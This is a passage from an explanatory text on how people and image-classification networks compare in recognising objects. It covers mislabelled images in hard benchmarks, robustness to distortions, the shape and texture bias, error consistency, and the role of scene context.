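where $\pi$ is the share of wrong labels at the start, *c* is the share of mislabelled images that pass the screen, *f* is the share of all images that pass, and $\theta$ is the share of wrong labels among those that pass. Here *f* is a little under 4%, which means that about 21% of the mislabelled images passed but fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Each time a stricter screen halved the number of images, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4.

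Many of the other images aren't hard in the intended sense either. About a quarter of the images that all 66 networks missed are correctly labelled but show several listed objects. Only 11% are correctly labelled, show a single listed object, and contain nothing that any of the networks could name.

Wrong labels affect published tests and can even reverse a conclusion about robustness. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that CLIP got wrong in all 324 crops tried. Guo found that 32% of the images ImageNet-Hard took from ImageNet have no correct answer among those it accepts. After Guo corrected the answers, partly with the help of other models, the effective robustness of 22 models trained on images and text rose from −3.7 points to +2.1 on the whole of ImageNet-Hard. On the half with human corrections, it rose from −12.5 to −8.4 but stayed negative.

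ImageNet-A seems to have avoided this problem. One person checked 200 of its images and found wrong labels on 10% of the 140 they could decide, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole. This may be because its makers had people pick out clear pictures of single objects after the screen. They also let the network choose only among the 200 categories in the test, which excludes more images without singling out the mislabelled ones. The check was small, though, and the person couldn't decide on the other 60 images, so the share of wrong labels in the sample could be anywhere from 7% to 37%.

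Guo also tested whether the difficult images stay difficult once those with doubtful labels are removed. Accuracy about doubled, but the models still got more than half of the remaining images wrong. The difficult images were the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 networks misclassified, and 36 other models, all trained on larger collections, averaged 22% on them. According to two independent relabellings, 444 of these images show the labelled object and nothing else on the list, and the same models averaged 44% on those. The results for ImageNetV2 were almost the same, with 23% on the difficult images and 45% on the 265 that passed the check.

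## How do people and ImageNet-trained networks compare on distorted pictures?

People recognise objects in noisy, blurred or otherwise distorted pictures better than networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs do. A network trained on one kind of distortion can beat people on that kind, but the training often doesn't help with other kinds. Some models trained on much larger collections match or exceed people's accuracy on most of the distortions tested, though they still tend to get different pictures wrong than people do.

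### A test with 16 everyday categories

It was hard to tell how much of the networks' loss of accuracy on ObjectNet came from objects that nobody could recognise. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing people as well. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three networks trained on ImageNet-1k, using 12 kinds of distortion.

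The test used 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair and airplane, so that people didn't have to memorise ImageNet's 1,000 categories. For each everyday category, the researchers added up the network's probabilities for all the ImageNet categories that belong to it (every breed of dog, for example). They took the everyday category with the highest total as the network's answer.

Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by random noise, and the person then had 1.5 seconds to click on a category. The researchers used the short display and the noise to limit the signals that later stages of visual processing in the brain send back to earlier ones, because the networks process each picture in a single pass and have no such feedback. The results therefore show what people recognise at a glance, and people might do better with more time.

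The researchers collected 82,880 answers, but most of the experiments had only five or six participants, all of them students. The pictures came from ImageNet's own training set, so the networks had already learned from the undistorted versions, which probably gave them an advantage.

An earlier version of the study, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), gives exact accuracies for one distortion, uniform noise. The pictures were grey and low-contrast, and the noise changed the brightness of every pixel by a random amount, up to a tenth of the range from black to white.

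| | Without noise (%) | With noise (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5 | 75.1 | 5.4 |
| VGG-16 | 89.9 | 44.0 | 45.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7 | 34.0 | 47.7 |
| AlexNet | 70.0 | 19.3 | 50.7 |

Without noise, VGG-16 was more accurate than people, so a test on clear pictures alone would have ranked it first.

In the full study, people and networks did about equally well on greyscale pictures and on pictures with inverted colours. People were ahead on the ten other distortions, slightly for low contrast and by a lot for noise, blur and rotation.

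As the distortions got stronger, the networks also gave a few answers much more often than the rest. The researchers measured this with entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{16} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of answers that went to category *i*. Answers spread evenly over the 16 categories give 4 bits, and the same answer every time gives 0. People's answers stayed fairly even, but under strong noise ResNet-152 answered "bottle" for almost every picture. All three networks' confidence also rose again at some of the higher noise levels, so a confidence threshold, like those used to reject unlisted objects, might not catch these mistakes.

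### Training on distorted pictures

The networks might have done badly only because they had never trained on such pictures. To test this, the researchers trained new networks, based on ResNet-50, on distorted pictures of the 16 categories. A network trained on one kind of distortion was consistently far more accurate than people on that kind. So networks of this type can classify very noisy pictures if they are trained on them.

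But the training mostly didn't carry over to other distortions. One network was trained on uniform noise and another on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. Each did little better than guessing on the other's noise, although the two kinds look similar to people.

Training a network on more kinds of distortion didn't make it reliable on a new kind. A single network could do well on all eight kinds it had trained on, but when the researchers left one of the two kinds of noise out of training, accuracy on that kind was only 11% to 14%. Guessing gives about 6%, and a network trained on the missing noise got over 70%.

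The researchers compared the two kinds of noise only informally in people, so there is no human score for salt-and-pepper noise. Still, people coped well with uniform noise after about ten minutes of practice at the task, while the networks needed to train on each kind of noise. A set of training distortions, like a list of categories, can't include everything that might come up.

The best-known benchmark for this kind of robustness is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2019. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to the ImageNet validation images, at five strengths each. The score for corruption *c* compares a network's errors with AlexNet's:

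$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Here $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate at strength *s*. The overall score is the average over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage, so a network with a score of 77 makes about 77% as many errors as AlexNet. ImageNet-C has no human scores, so it can rank networks but can't compare them with people.

### Shape and texture

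*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) proposes that networks struggle with distorted pictures because they rely on textures such as fur or skin, which noise can easily disrupt, while people recognise objects mainly by shape.

To test this, the researchers made pictures in which shape and texture pointed to different answers, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used a technique called style transfer, in which a computer adjusts the pixels of a new picture until it meets two conditions. A network's features for the new picture have to match those for the cat at each position, which keeps the cat's outline. The features also have to occur together as often as they do in a picture of elephant skin, which the computer checks by calculating, for each pair of features *i* and *j*,

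$$G_{ij} = \sum_p F_i(p)\, F_j(p)$$

where $F_i(p)$ is the strength of feature *i* at position *p*. Because the formula adds up all positions, it captures the wrinkles in the skin but not where they are.

The researchers made 1,280 of these pictures from separate images of objects and textures that all four tested networks had classified correctly. Ten people then clicked on the category they saw in each picture. The researchers told them there was no right answer and didn't mention shape or texture. The table gives shape answers as a share of all answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

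| | Shape answers (%) |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 |

These shares leave out the many pictures for which people or networks gave some other answer.

ImageNet seems to encourage networks to rely on small details. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, without information about how they fitted together, still reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, so a network can get a respectable score without recognising an object's overall shape. Texture may therefore be a shortcut, meaning a cue that works on the benchmark's images but fails under other conditions.

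The researchers repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for an ordinary ResNet-50. It reached 82.6% top-5 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, partly because its training started from the weights of a network already trained on them. The ordinary ResNet-50 reached only 16.4% on the repainted pictures.

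The new network also did better on almost every distortion except blur, and came close to people's accuracy, although it hadn't trained on any of the distortions. Training on ordinary and repainted pictures together lowered the error score on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 69.3. Changing the pictures in a fixed benchmark can therefore reduce the weakness on distorted pictures without adding new labelled objects, so the weakness isn't built into this type of network.

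### Does texture explain the difference?

Later research questions both how strongly networks prefer texture and whether this preference explains their trouble with distortions.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the original test biased the networks towards texture and the people towards shape. The elephant skin covered the background as well as the cat, which gave the networks more texture to respond to. The textures also included colours and parts of outlines, which makes it harder to tell what the networks were responding to. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

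Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of setting cues against each other. Twenty people and a range of networks classified ordinary photographs, smoothed photographs with less texture, and photographs cut into square tiles and shuffled. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy on the smoothed photographs and 83% on those with 9 large shuffled tiles. With 36 small tiles it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. The researchers conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outlines of an object's parts.

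The result for small tiles is good evidence against the strongest version of the texture claim. Shuffling leaves the texture inside each tile intact, so a network that relied on texture alone should have stayed accurate. The result for smoothing is weaker evidence. By the researchers' measurements, at almost the same setting, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 tiles left less than a fifth of the shape. If smoothing had removed as much texture as shuffling removed shape, the network might have lost much more accuracy.

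There is also evidence against the other part of the explanation, that a preference for shape makes a network robust. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested networks trained to resist deliberate tampering with pixels. Networks with more of this training chose shape more often but did worse on random distortions. So shape preference alone can't explain why repainting helps. It may help because it varies the fine details so much. Burgert and colleagues cite evidence that repainting may improve robustness whether or not the network comes to prefer shape.

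A network's preference for shape also depends on what it learns to do. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, trained 11 versions of the same network on the same pictures. The versions ranged from one that learned only to name the category to one that learned only which pictures are likely to occur. Those that learned a mixture of the two came closest to people's preference for shape.

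### What narrowed the gap

By 2021 there were many new ways to train image models, and the *Partial success* study compared 52 models with 90 people. The participants gave 85,120 answers on 17 sets of pictures, again with 16 categories and a 200-millisecond display. Twelve used the distortions from 2018, and the other five were sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, repainted pictures, and pictures with conflicting shape and texture.

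| Change in training or design | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learning from pictures without labels | Little difference overall |
| Training to resist deliberate tampering | Worse on random distortions |
| Vision transformers instead of convolutional networks | Better, even with the same million pictures |
| Much larger training sets (14 to 940 million pictures) | The largest improvement |

Convolutional networks, such as ResNet, apply small filters across a picture, while vision transformers divide it into patches and can relate any patch to any other. The best transformer, trained on 14 million pictures, and Noisy Student, trained on 300 million, were both more accurate than people on average over the 17 sets. Both learned from far more pictures than ImageNet-1k contains, so their results don't show that a network can reach human accuracy by training on that benchmark alone.

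Three of the models that learned without labels did much better than the rest on noise and low contrast. But ordinary networks did just as well when the researchers trained them on pictures cropped, recoloured and blurred in the same way as those three models' pictures. The advantage came from these changes and not from learning without labels.

CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pictures with captions, scored close to people on all the measures in the study. To find out why, the researchers relabelled ImageNet with CLIP's answers and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but this didn't make the network more robust. A ResNet-50 trained in the same way as CLIP did very badly, so neither better labels nor captions were enough alone. CLIP's training data probably also included more greyscale and low-contrast pictures than ImageNet-1k. Researchers later built LAION-C from distortions meant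 to be unfamiliar even to models trained on web-scale data.

### How much do children need to see?

In 2023, Lukas Huber, Robert Geirhos and Felix Wichmann tested how well children recognise distorted pictures. Even the youngest, aged four to six, did better than networks trained on ImageNet, and the children relied on shape much as adults do. The researchers also estimated how many images the children had seen in their lives, to check whether people become robust to distortion by seeing more pictures, as networks may. They concluded that children need relatively little data.

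The number of images a child has seen depends heavily on what counts as an image. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has been awake for about 79 million seconds by age five. At one image per second, that is about 60 times as many images as ImageNet-1k contains, but less than a tenth of the 940 million in the largest training set from 2021. Most of these images would be nearly identical to the one before, so a child has seen far fewer different scenes. But a child can also walk around an object and pick it up, which provides information that separate photographs don't.

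### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

A network and a person with the same accuracy may be recognising pictures in quite different ways. One way to investigate this is to check whether they get the same pictures wrong. Two accurate observers will agree on most pictures simply because both are usually right, so researchers use a measure called error consistency, or Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this. If *A* and *B* have accuracies $p_A$ and $p_B$ and make their mistakes independently, the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong should be

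$$p_{\text{exp}} = p_A p_B + (1 - p_A)(1 - p_B)$$

Kappa compares this with the share actually observed:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose two observers each get 80 out of 100 pictures right. By chance, they should agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. If they actually agree on 84%, then

$$\kappa = \frac{0.84 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.5$$

If two observers miss the same 20 of 100 pictures, kappa is 1. If they each miss 20 but never the same picture, they agree on only 60%, and kappa is −0.25. Each observer's accuracy is 80% in both cases.

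In the ImageNet contest's own human test, the first annotator and GoogLeNet were both right or both wrong on 92% of the 1,500 images. Their accuracies alone would lead us to expect 89%, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only about 0.3.

A high kappa doesn't prove that two observers use the same strategy, because some pictures are hard for anyone. A low kappa is better evidence that their strategies differ, as long as each observer's mistakes are reasonably consistent. Chang Ortega and colleagues put the typical kappa between two people at about 0.39 on the 2021 test, which is a more realistic target for a model than a perfect 1.

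In *Partial success*, Geirhos and colleagues found that more accurate models made mistakes more like people's on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred pictures and pictures with conflicting cues. On sketches, CLIP agreed with people almost as much as people agreed with each other. On the other 12 sets of pictures, the best models were more accurate than people, but higher accuracy didn't make their mistakes more human-like.

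Most of the networks agreed closely with each other, even when their designs were very different. This may be because they had learned the same shortcuts from the same pictures. In support, the researchers report that two networks of different designs trained on the same pictures agreed more than two networks of the same design, one trained on ordinary ImageNet and the other on a repainted version.

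### How mistakes change with difficulty

An average over many distortions can hide differences between easy and hard pictures. It is also unclear how to compare, say, a certain amount of blur with a certain amount of noise. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, put all distortions on one scale by measuring how much they reduce people's accuracy. They reused the human answers from 2021 for 14 of the 17 sets and calculated a score for each strength of each distortion:

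$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}}, \qquad l = \ln\left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)$$

Here *a* is a person's accuracy, $\bar{l}_d$ and $\bar{l}_{ud}$ are the averages of *l* on distorted and undistorted pictures, and $s_{ud}$ is the standard deviation of *l* on undistorted pictures. People's *l* on undistorted pictures averaged 2.14 (about 89% accuracy), with a standard deviation of 0.28. If a distortion lowers everyone's accuracy to 75%, *l* falls to 1.10 and the score is about −3.7.

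A statistical model sorted these scores into four groups. The easiest group included the undistorted pictures, and people did no better than guessing on the hardest. Xu and colleagues left the hardest group out of their comparison with models, because mistakes mean little when people are only guessing. They call the two middle groups near-OOD and far-OOD, although "OOD" here refers to how hard the pictures are for people, not to what a model was trained on.

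Researchers tested 31 models and combined kappa with a second measure, how often a model and a person who both get a picture wrong give the same wrong answer. They then divided each model's agreement with people by the agreement between people.

| Difficulty for people | Whose mistakes were most like people's |
|---|---|
| Moderate (near-OOD) | Vision-language models and convolutional networks, ahead of vision transformers |
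| High (far-OOD) | Vision-language models and vision transformers, ahead of convolutional networks |

Vision-language models, such as CLIP, were the most consistent across the two groups, but no model agreed with people as much as people agreed with each other. Vision transformers made the least human-like mistakes on moderately difficult pictures, though they were often at least as accurate as the other models.

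All the convolutional networks and most of the transformers were pretrained on ImageNet-1k, so the comparison between them is fairly well controlled. The vision-language models were trained on much larger collections and on captions, so their advantage could come from either. Only four people were tested at each strength of each distortion, which makes the human baseline uncertain, especially for very difficult pictures, where mistakes varied more from person to person.

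## How do people use context, and how do networks use it?

People and networks both use an object's surroundings to identify it, and both make more mistakes when the surroundings are unusual. Networks can depend so heavily on the backgrounds in their training photographs that they fail to identify objects in new places. People also use context to work out what is happening in a picture, an ability the ImageNet challenge didn't test.

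### Two meanings of "judging context"

Russakovsky's remark that people can judge the context of an image could refer to either of two abilities. One is using the surroundings to work out what an object is. For example, someone who glimpses a large red vehicle on a city street may take it for a fire engine, but in a field they would more likely take it for a tractor. The other is understanding what is happening in the scene, such as whether the firefighters beside the engine are putting out a fire or showing the engine to schoolchildren.

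A test with one label per picture rewards the use of surroundings, because a network that has learned where fire engines usually appear will get more labels right. But the test doesn't measure whether the network recognises what is happening, since "fire engine" is marked correct whether the picture shows a fire or a school visit.

### Context as evidence

Suppose a picture shows a blurry animal that is either a cow or a dog. Probability theory gives a rule for combining what the animal looks like with where it is. If *o* is the appearance of the object and *s* is the scene, then

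$$\frac{P(\text{cow} \mid o, s)}{P(\text{dog} \mid o, s)} = \frac{P(\text{cow} \mid s)}{P(\text{dog} \mid s)} \times \frac{P(o \mid \text{cow})}{P(o \mid \text{dog})}$$

The odds that an animal is a cow rather than a dog, given both its appearance and the scene, equal the odds given the scene alone times the strength of the evidence from its appearance. The odds given the scene are the number of cows for every dog in places like this. The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely a cow is than a dog to look like this. The rule assumes that a cow or a dog looks the same in every scene, which is only roughly true, since long grass hides an animal's legs.

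| Scene | Odds given the scene (cow to dog) | Object evidence | Odds after both | Probability of cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasture, blurry animal | 10 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 40 to 1 | 98% |
| Beach, blurry animal | 1 to 20 | 4 to 1 | 1 to 5 | 17% |
| Beach, clear view | 1 to 20 | 200 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

The blurry animal on the beach is probably a dog, even though it looks more like a cow. Someone who ignored the beach would say "cow" and be wrong five times out of six. If the view were clear, the animal's appearance would outweigh the scene, and the right answer would be "cow". Context therefore matters most when the object is hard to make out.

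A fixed-list classifier can follow this rule, because it adds up evidence from its features and softmax turns the difference between two scores into odds:

$$\frac{p_{\text{cow}}}{p_{\text{dog}}} = e^{z_{\text{cow}} - z_{\text{dog}}}$$

Suppose some features respond only to the animal and others only to the background. If the animal features give cow a score lead of 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) and the pasture features add 2.30 (the logarithm of 10), the total lead is 3.69. This gives odds of 40 to 1, because adding the scores has the same effect as multiplying the odds. Real features don't separate so neatly, but the example shows that using the background isn't a fault in itself.

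The network can get these odds wrong because it learns them from the training photographs. If they include many cows in pastures and none on beaches, it might learn odds of 1 to 2,000 for a cow on a beach instead of 1 to 20. Then even the clear view, at 200 to 1, leaves odds of 1 to 10, and the network labels the cow a dog. It has used the background as a shortcut, and an ordinary test won't reveal this if its photographs come from the same source, because cows are just as rare on beaches there.

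### What unusual surroundings cost people

In 1975, the psychologist Stephen Palmer showed students a line drawing of a scene, such as a kitchen, and then briefly showed them a drawing of an object to name. ShortCutsTV (2017), a teaching sheet about the experiment, reports that 64 students correctly named 83% of objects that fitted the scene, such as a loaf after a kitchen, and 63% of objects shown without a scene. When the object did not fit the scene, they named 49% correctly if it looked like nothing that belonged there, such as a drum after a kitchen, and 40% if it resembled something that did belong, such as a mailbox shaped like a loaf.

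The odds rule would predict the low score for the mailbox. A brief view of a mailbox that looks like a loaf does little to distinguish the two objects, and the kitchen setting makes a loaf much more likely.

In 2004, Jodi Davenport and Mary Potter showed people colour photographs in which the object and the scene appeared together. *Context in Object and Scene Perception* (Davenport, 2005) describes the experiments. They pasted 28 objects into backgrounds where they belonged, such as a zebra on an African plain and a sofa in a living room. They then swapped the objects in pairs, so that the zebra stood in the living room. The objects that belonged also came from other photographs, so both kinds of picture were composites. Each picture appeared for 80 milliseconds, followed by a jumble of picture fragments, and people typed what they had seen. Nobody saw the same object or background twice.

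| Correct answers (%) | Fitting | Shown alone | Unfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer: naming an object after a scene | 83 | 63 | 49 (40 for lookalikes) |
| Davenport and Potter: naming an object in a scene | 82 | 91 | 68 |
| Davenport and Potter: naming the background | 70 | 68 | 54 |

People's accuracy at naming objects was 14 points lower when the background didn't fit the object than when it did. An unfitting object also made the background harder to name. Only 12 people took part in each experiment, so the exact figures are uncertain. But *Does object view influence the scene consistency effect?* (2015) also found that people named objects more accurately against fitting backgrounds.

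A fitting scene raised accuracy by 20 points in Palmer's experiment, but in Davenport and Potter's, people did best with no background. The results probably differ because Palmer's students saw each object by itself after the scene had gone, while Davenport and Potter's participants had to pick the object out of a photograph. Davenport suggests that an isolated object has a clearer outline. Surroundings can therefore provide evidence about an object while also making it harder to see.

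### Objects that float or are the wrong size

An object can also be in the right kind of scene but the wrong place. *Scene Perception* (Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz, 1982) proposes that five relations distinguish a normal scene from a collection of unrelated objects. Most objects rest on something, hide what is behind them, appear in some scenes and not others, have usual positions in those scenes, and have a familiar size compared with other things.

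The researchers made 247 line drawings in which an object either looked normal or broke between one and three of these relations. Ninety-six students each saw every drawing for 150 milliseconds, too short for them to move their eyes to a second place. Before each drawing, the student read the name of an object, such as "fire hydrant". Afterwards, a dot marked a position, and the student said whether the named object had been there.

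Students missed 24.9% of the objects in normal positions and 45.0% of those that broke a relation. When they detected an object that broke a relation, they took 31 milliseconds longer on average. Some of the difference in misses was due to the objects' size, their distance from the centre of the picture, and how well other lines camouflaged them. After adjusting for these factors and for which objects appeared, the researchers still found a difference of 12.6 percentage points.

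To compare the five relations, they used a measure called *d′* ("d-prime"), which takes account of wrong "yes" answers as well as misses:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

*H* is the share of "yes" answers when the object was there, *F* is the share when it wasn't, and *z* converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. A score of zero means people can't tell whether the object was there, and a higher score means they can tell more reliably.

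| Relation broken | Example | *d′* |
|---|---|---|
| None | A hydrant on the pavement | 1.70 |
| Hiding the background | A building shows through the hydrant | 1.77 |
| Usual scene | A hydrant in a kitchen | 1.42 |
| Support | A hydrant floating in the air | 1.24 |
| Usual position | A hydrant on top of a mailbox | 1.05 |
| Usual size | A hydrant bigger than a building | 0.61 |

A list of the objects in the picture wouldn't reveal anything odd about the hydrant on the mailbox, because both objects belong on a street. To be affected by the hydrant's position, people must register how the objects are arranged as well as which ones are there. In *Spatial context in recognition*, Bar and Ullman (1996) also found that people recognised objects faster and with fewer errors when the objects in a scene were in their proper positions.

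One strange object in a scene didn't make people worse at detecting the others. If a giant sofa floated above a street, students were no more likely to miss a normal hydrant on the pavement below. Biederman and colleagues conclude that people still recognised the scene as a street, and that this made the sofa harder to detect.

### Do people see differently or guess differently?

Unusual surroundings change people's answers, but it isn't clear that they change what people see. Henderson (1992), in *Object Identification in Context*, points out that people may guess. A student who saw only a vague shape in a kitchen might answer "no" to "fire hydrant" because kitchens don't have hydrants. Or people may identify the odd object but have trouble remembering it because it doesn't fit the scene.

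Biederman and colleagues argue that guessing can't explain their main result. If students had answered "no" whenever something at the marked position looked out of place, they should have given fewer wrong "yes" answers there, but they gave slightly more. However, the students did guess based on how probable an object was in the scene, as they were less likely to wrongly say "yes" to an improbable object, such as a truck in a kitchen, than to a probable one, such as a frying pan.

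Davenport explains that the original calculation averaged the wrong "yes" answers for fitting and unfitting names. People say "yes" more readily to fitting names, so the average made them seem better at detecting fitting objects than they were. When Henderson and Andrew Hollingworth calculated the rates separately in 1998, the advantage for fitting objects disappeared. They also found no advantage when people chose between two objects that both fitted the scene or both didn't.

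Davenport objects that in these experiments the object that didn't fit the scene was always the one people had to identify, and that the same objects and scenes appeared many times. In her experiment with Potter, people had no list of names to choose from. If they had guessed from the background, they would have called the zebra in the living room a sofa, but they made this kind of error once in 168 trials.

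These results conflict less than they seem to. If two possible answers fit a scene equally well, the odds given the scene are 1 to 1, so by the odds rule the scene should make no difference. Asking people to choose between two such objects is therefore a good test of whether context sharpens vision, and the result suggests that it doesn't. But the result doesn't show that people ignore context when they decide what something is. Davenport and Potter's participants may have combined a partial view of the object with what they knew about the scene, rather than guessing blindly.

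A comparison with networks only requires that surroundings affect people's answers in some way, since a network's answer also combines evidence from the object and the background. The time limit matters more, because all these experiments gave people only a brief glimpse, so the object evidence was often weak. With a second or two to look, almost everyone would recognise a zebra in a living room.

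### Animals at new camera sites

Camera traps are cameras that biologists fix in one place to photograph passing animals automatically. They are useful for testing the effect of context because each camera's background barely changes from one picture to the next. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), by Sara Beery and colleagues, used pictures from 20 of these cameras. Networks trained on pictures from some locations did well at those locations but poorly at new ones. The drop was larger for networks that named the animals than for those that only had to find them.

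A fixed camera makes it easy for a network to learn a shortcut. If one camera mostly photographs coyotes, for example, a rock in the corner of its pictures is good evidence that an animal is a coyote. This shortcut also works on new pictures from that camera. At another location that rock is missing, and a different rock may have become evidence for raccoons.

But a new location changes more than the background. The researchers also mention lighting, and *WildIng* (2026), which tests a newer model on the same collection, lists difficulties such as motion blur, vegetation in front of the animal, and animals very close to the camera. These problems can occur anywhere but may be more common at some locations. The drop in accuracy is good evidence that networks trained on a few places do badly elsewhere, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from the background.

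Moving a network to another region can be worse. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, report that accuracy sometimes falls "catastrophically" because both the backgrounds and some of the species are new to the network. They propose using a general detector to find the animal and a classifier trained on a small set of labelled pictures to name it. *WildIng* uses pictures from the Serengeti that a detector has already cropped to the animal, which removes most of the background. Cropping can't help with a new species, though, and Beery, Morris and Yang's classifier still needs labelled examples.

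### Swapped backgrounds and transplanted objects

ObjectNet can't isolate the effect of the background either, because it changes the object's orientation and the camera angle at the same time.

In 2020, Kai Xiao and colleagues separated objects from backgrounds in ImageNet pictures. They grouped some of the thousand categories into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and musical instrument, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures, either of the same broad category or of a random one. Both versions had unnatural edges from the pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them showed how much the networks depended on the background. Davenport and Potter's experiment controlled for these edges in the same way.

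The networks were less accurate with random backgrounds, and they could name the category more often than chance from the background alone. When researchers searched for the most misleading background for each object, they could make a network misclassify up to about 88% of the objects it had recognised in other pictures. That figure is a worst case, not the failure rate on ordinary photographs. A person might also make mistakes with some of these backgrounds, especially at a glance, but the researchers chose them to mislead the networks.

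Xiao and colleagues also found that more accurate networks tended to depend less on the background. This is some evidence that networks improved on ImageNet by recognising objects better, not only by learning more about typical backgrounds. A more accurate network can get stronger evidence from the object, so the scene should matter less, as it does when the cow is in clear view.

In 2018, Amir Rosenfeld, Richard Zemel and John Tsotsos tested object detectors, which name the objects in a picture and draw a box around each. They cut an object out of one picture and moved it around in another. In their best-known example, a detector sometimes missed an elephant pasted into a living room or gave it a different name, depending on where it was. Adding the elephant could also change the names the detector gave to other objects, including some the elephant didn't touch.

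This differs from the human result from 1982, in which a strange object was harder to detect but didn't make the other objects harder to detect. The comparison is informal, because Rosenfeld and colleagues presented examples of failures and didn't test people on the same pictures. The sharp edges of a pasted elephant may also disturb a detector, whether or not elephants belong in living rooms. Even so, moving the elephant slightly shouldn't change the detector's label for it, since the elephant and the scene stay the same.

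### People and models on the same pictures

Mengmi Zhang, Claire Tseng and Gabriel Kreiman compared people and models directly in 2020. They asked people to name a marked object in a photograph and changed one aspect of its surroundings at a time, such as how much of them was visible, how sharp they were, or whether they were arranged normally. Surroundings helped people more when the object was small, which makes sense because a small object itself gives less evidence. Surroundings that didn't fit the object made people less accurate.

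The researchers then built a network with two parts, one for the object and one for the whole picture. It came close to human accuracy across many of these conditions without separate training for each. At least in this task, then, a network can use context much as people do when its designers give it separate information about the object and the scene. An ordinary ImageNet classifier gets only a picture and a label, and has to learn which pixels belong to the object.

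In 2021, Philipp Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of breaking the usual relations between objects and their surroundings, much as Biederman and colleagues had done with line drawings. They used a simulated home with 36 kinds of object, which they could make float, change in size, or put in rooms where they didn't belong. People were less accurate on these unusual scenes. Standard models did worse than people on them, while a new model built to combine the object with its context reached about human accuracy.

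These two studies provide the best evidence that people and networks can respond to context in similar ways. But in both, the people who designed the test also designed the model that did well on it, and a short list of household objects in a simulated home is much narrower than what people encounter. The studies also don't show that a model trained only on ImageNet-1k would respond this way, because their models were trained to name an object in its surroundings, and ImageNet's single labels don't provide that training.

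### Understanding what is happening

Besides identifying objects, people can tell very quickly whether a scene makes sense. In a second experiment, Biederman and colleagues told 48 people which object to look at and where it would appear. They then showed the drawing for 150 milliseconds and asked whether the object was normal or broke one of the five relations. People spotted 88% of the violations and wrongly reported one for 10.3% of the normal objects. They were much more likely to miss a violation when the background showed through the object.

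People were also quicker to notice something wrong when an object broke more than one relation. For example, they reacted faster to a floating object if it was also in the wrong kind of scene. If people always checked for support before considering an object's meaning, the wrong scene wouldn't have made them faster. The researchers conclude that people register these relations at about the same time as they identify the object.

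In *The Perception of Relations*, a review of more recent experiments, Hafri and Firestone argue that vision picks out relations between things automatically, much as it does colour and shape. A person looking at a kitchen sees an apple in a bowl and the bowl on a table, not just an apple, a bowl and a table.

A fixed-list classifier would give the same label to a picture of a dog chasing a child and one of a child chasing a dog. Vision-language models such as CLIP can at least attempt to tell them apart, because they score how well a sentence fits a picture. In 2022, Tristan Thrush and colleagues introduced Winoground, a test with 400 examples, each with two pictures and two captions. The two captions use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants".

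On the strictest measure, a model has to pass four comparisons. It must give each picture's correct caption a higher score than the other caption, and give each caption's correct picture a higher score than the other picture. A model that produces random scores passes all four only when the two correct pairings have the two highest scores, which happens with probability

$$\frac{2! \times 2!}{4!} = \frac{1}{6} \approx 17\%$$

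People passed 85.5% of the time and CLIP about 8%, which is worse than chance. CLIP can recognise plants and lightbulbs, so most of its difficulty must be in matching the order of the words to the arrangement of the objects. Some items also depend on unusual phrasing or small details, so the test measures more than scene understanding. Multimodal language models have since scored much higher than CLIP.

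Explaining why a scene is strange is harder still. In 2023, Nitzan Bitton-Guetta and colleagues made a set of 500 odd pictures to test this, including one of Albert Einstein holding a smartphone. To see what is wrong, a viewer has to recognise Einstein and know that he died long before smartphones existed. The models of the time were clearly worse than people at explaining what was wrong. Explaining such pictures is much closer to what most people would mean by judging an image's context, and it draws on knowledge that ImageNet's labels don't provide.

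### Unexpected objects and extra legs

Newer models have learned a great deal about which objects and scenes usually go together, but this can also cause errors. ORIC, a benchmark from 2025, tests multimodal language models on objects that are present but unexpected, and on objects that are absent but would fit the scene. Models missed some of the unexpected objects and reported some of the absent ones.

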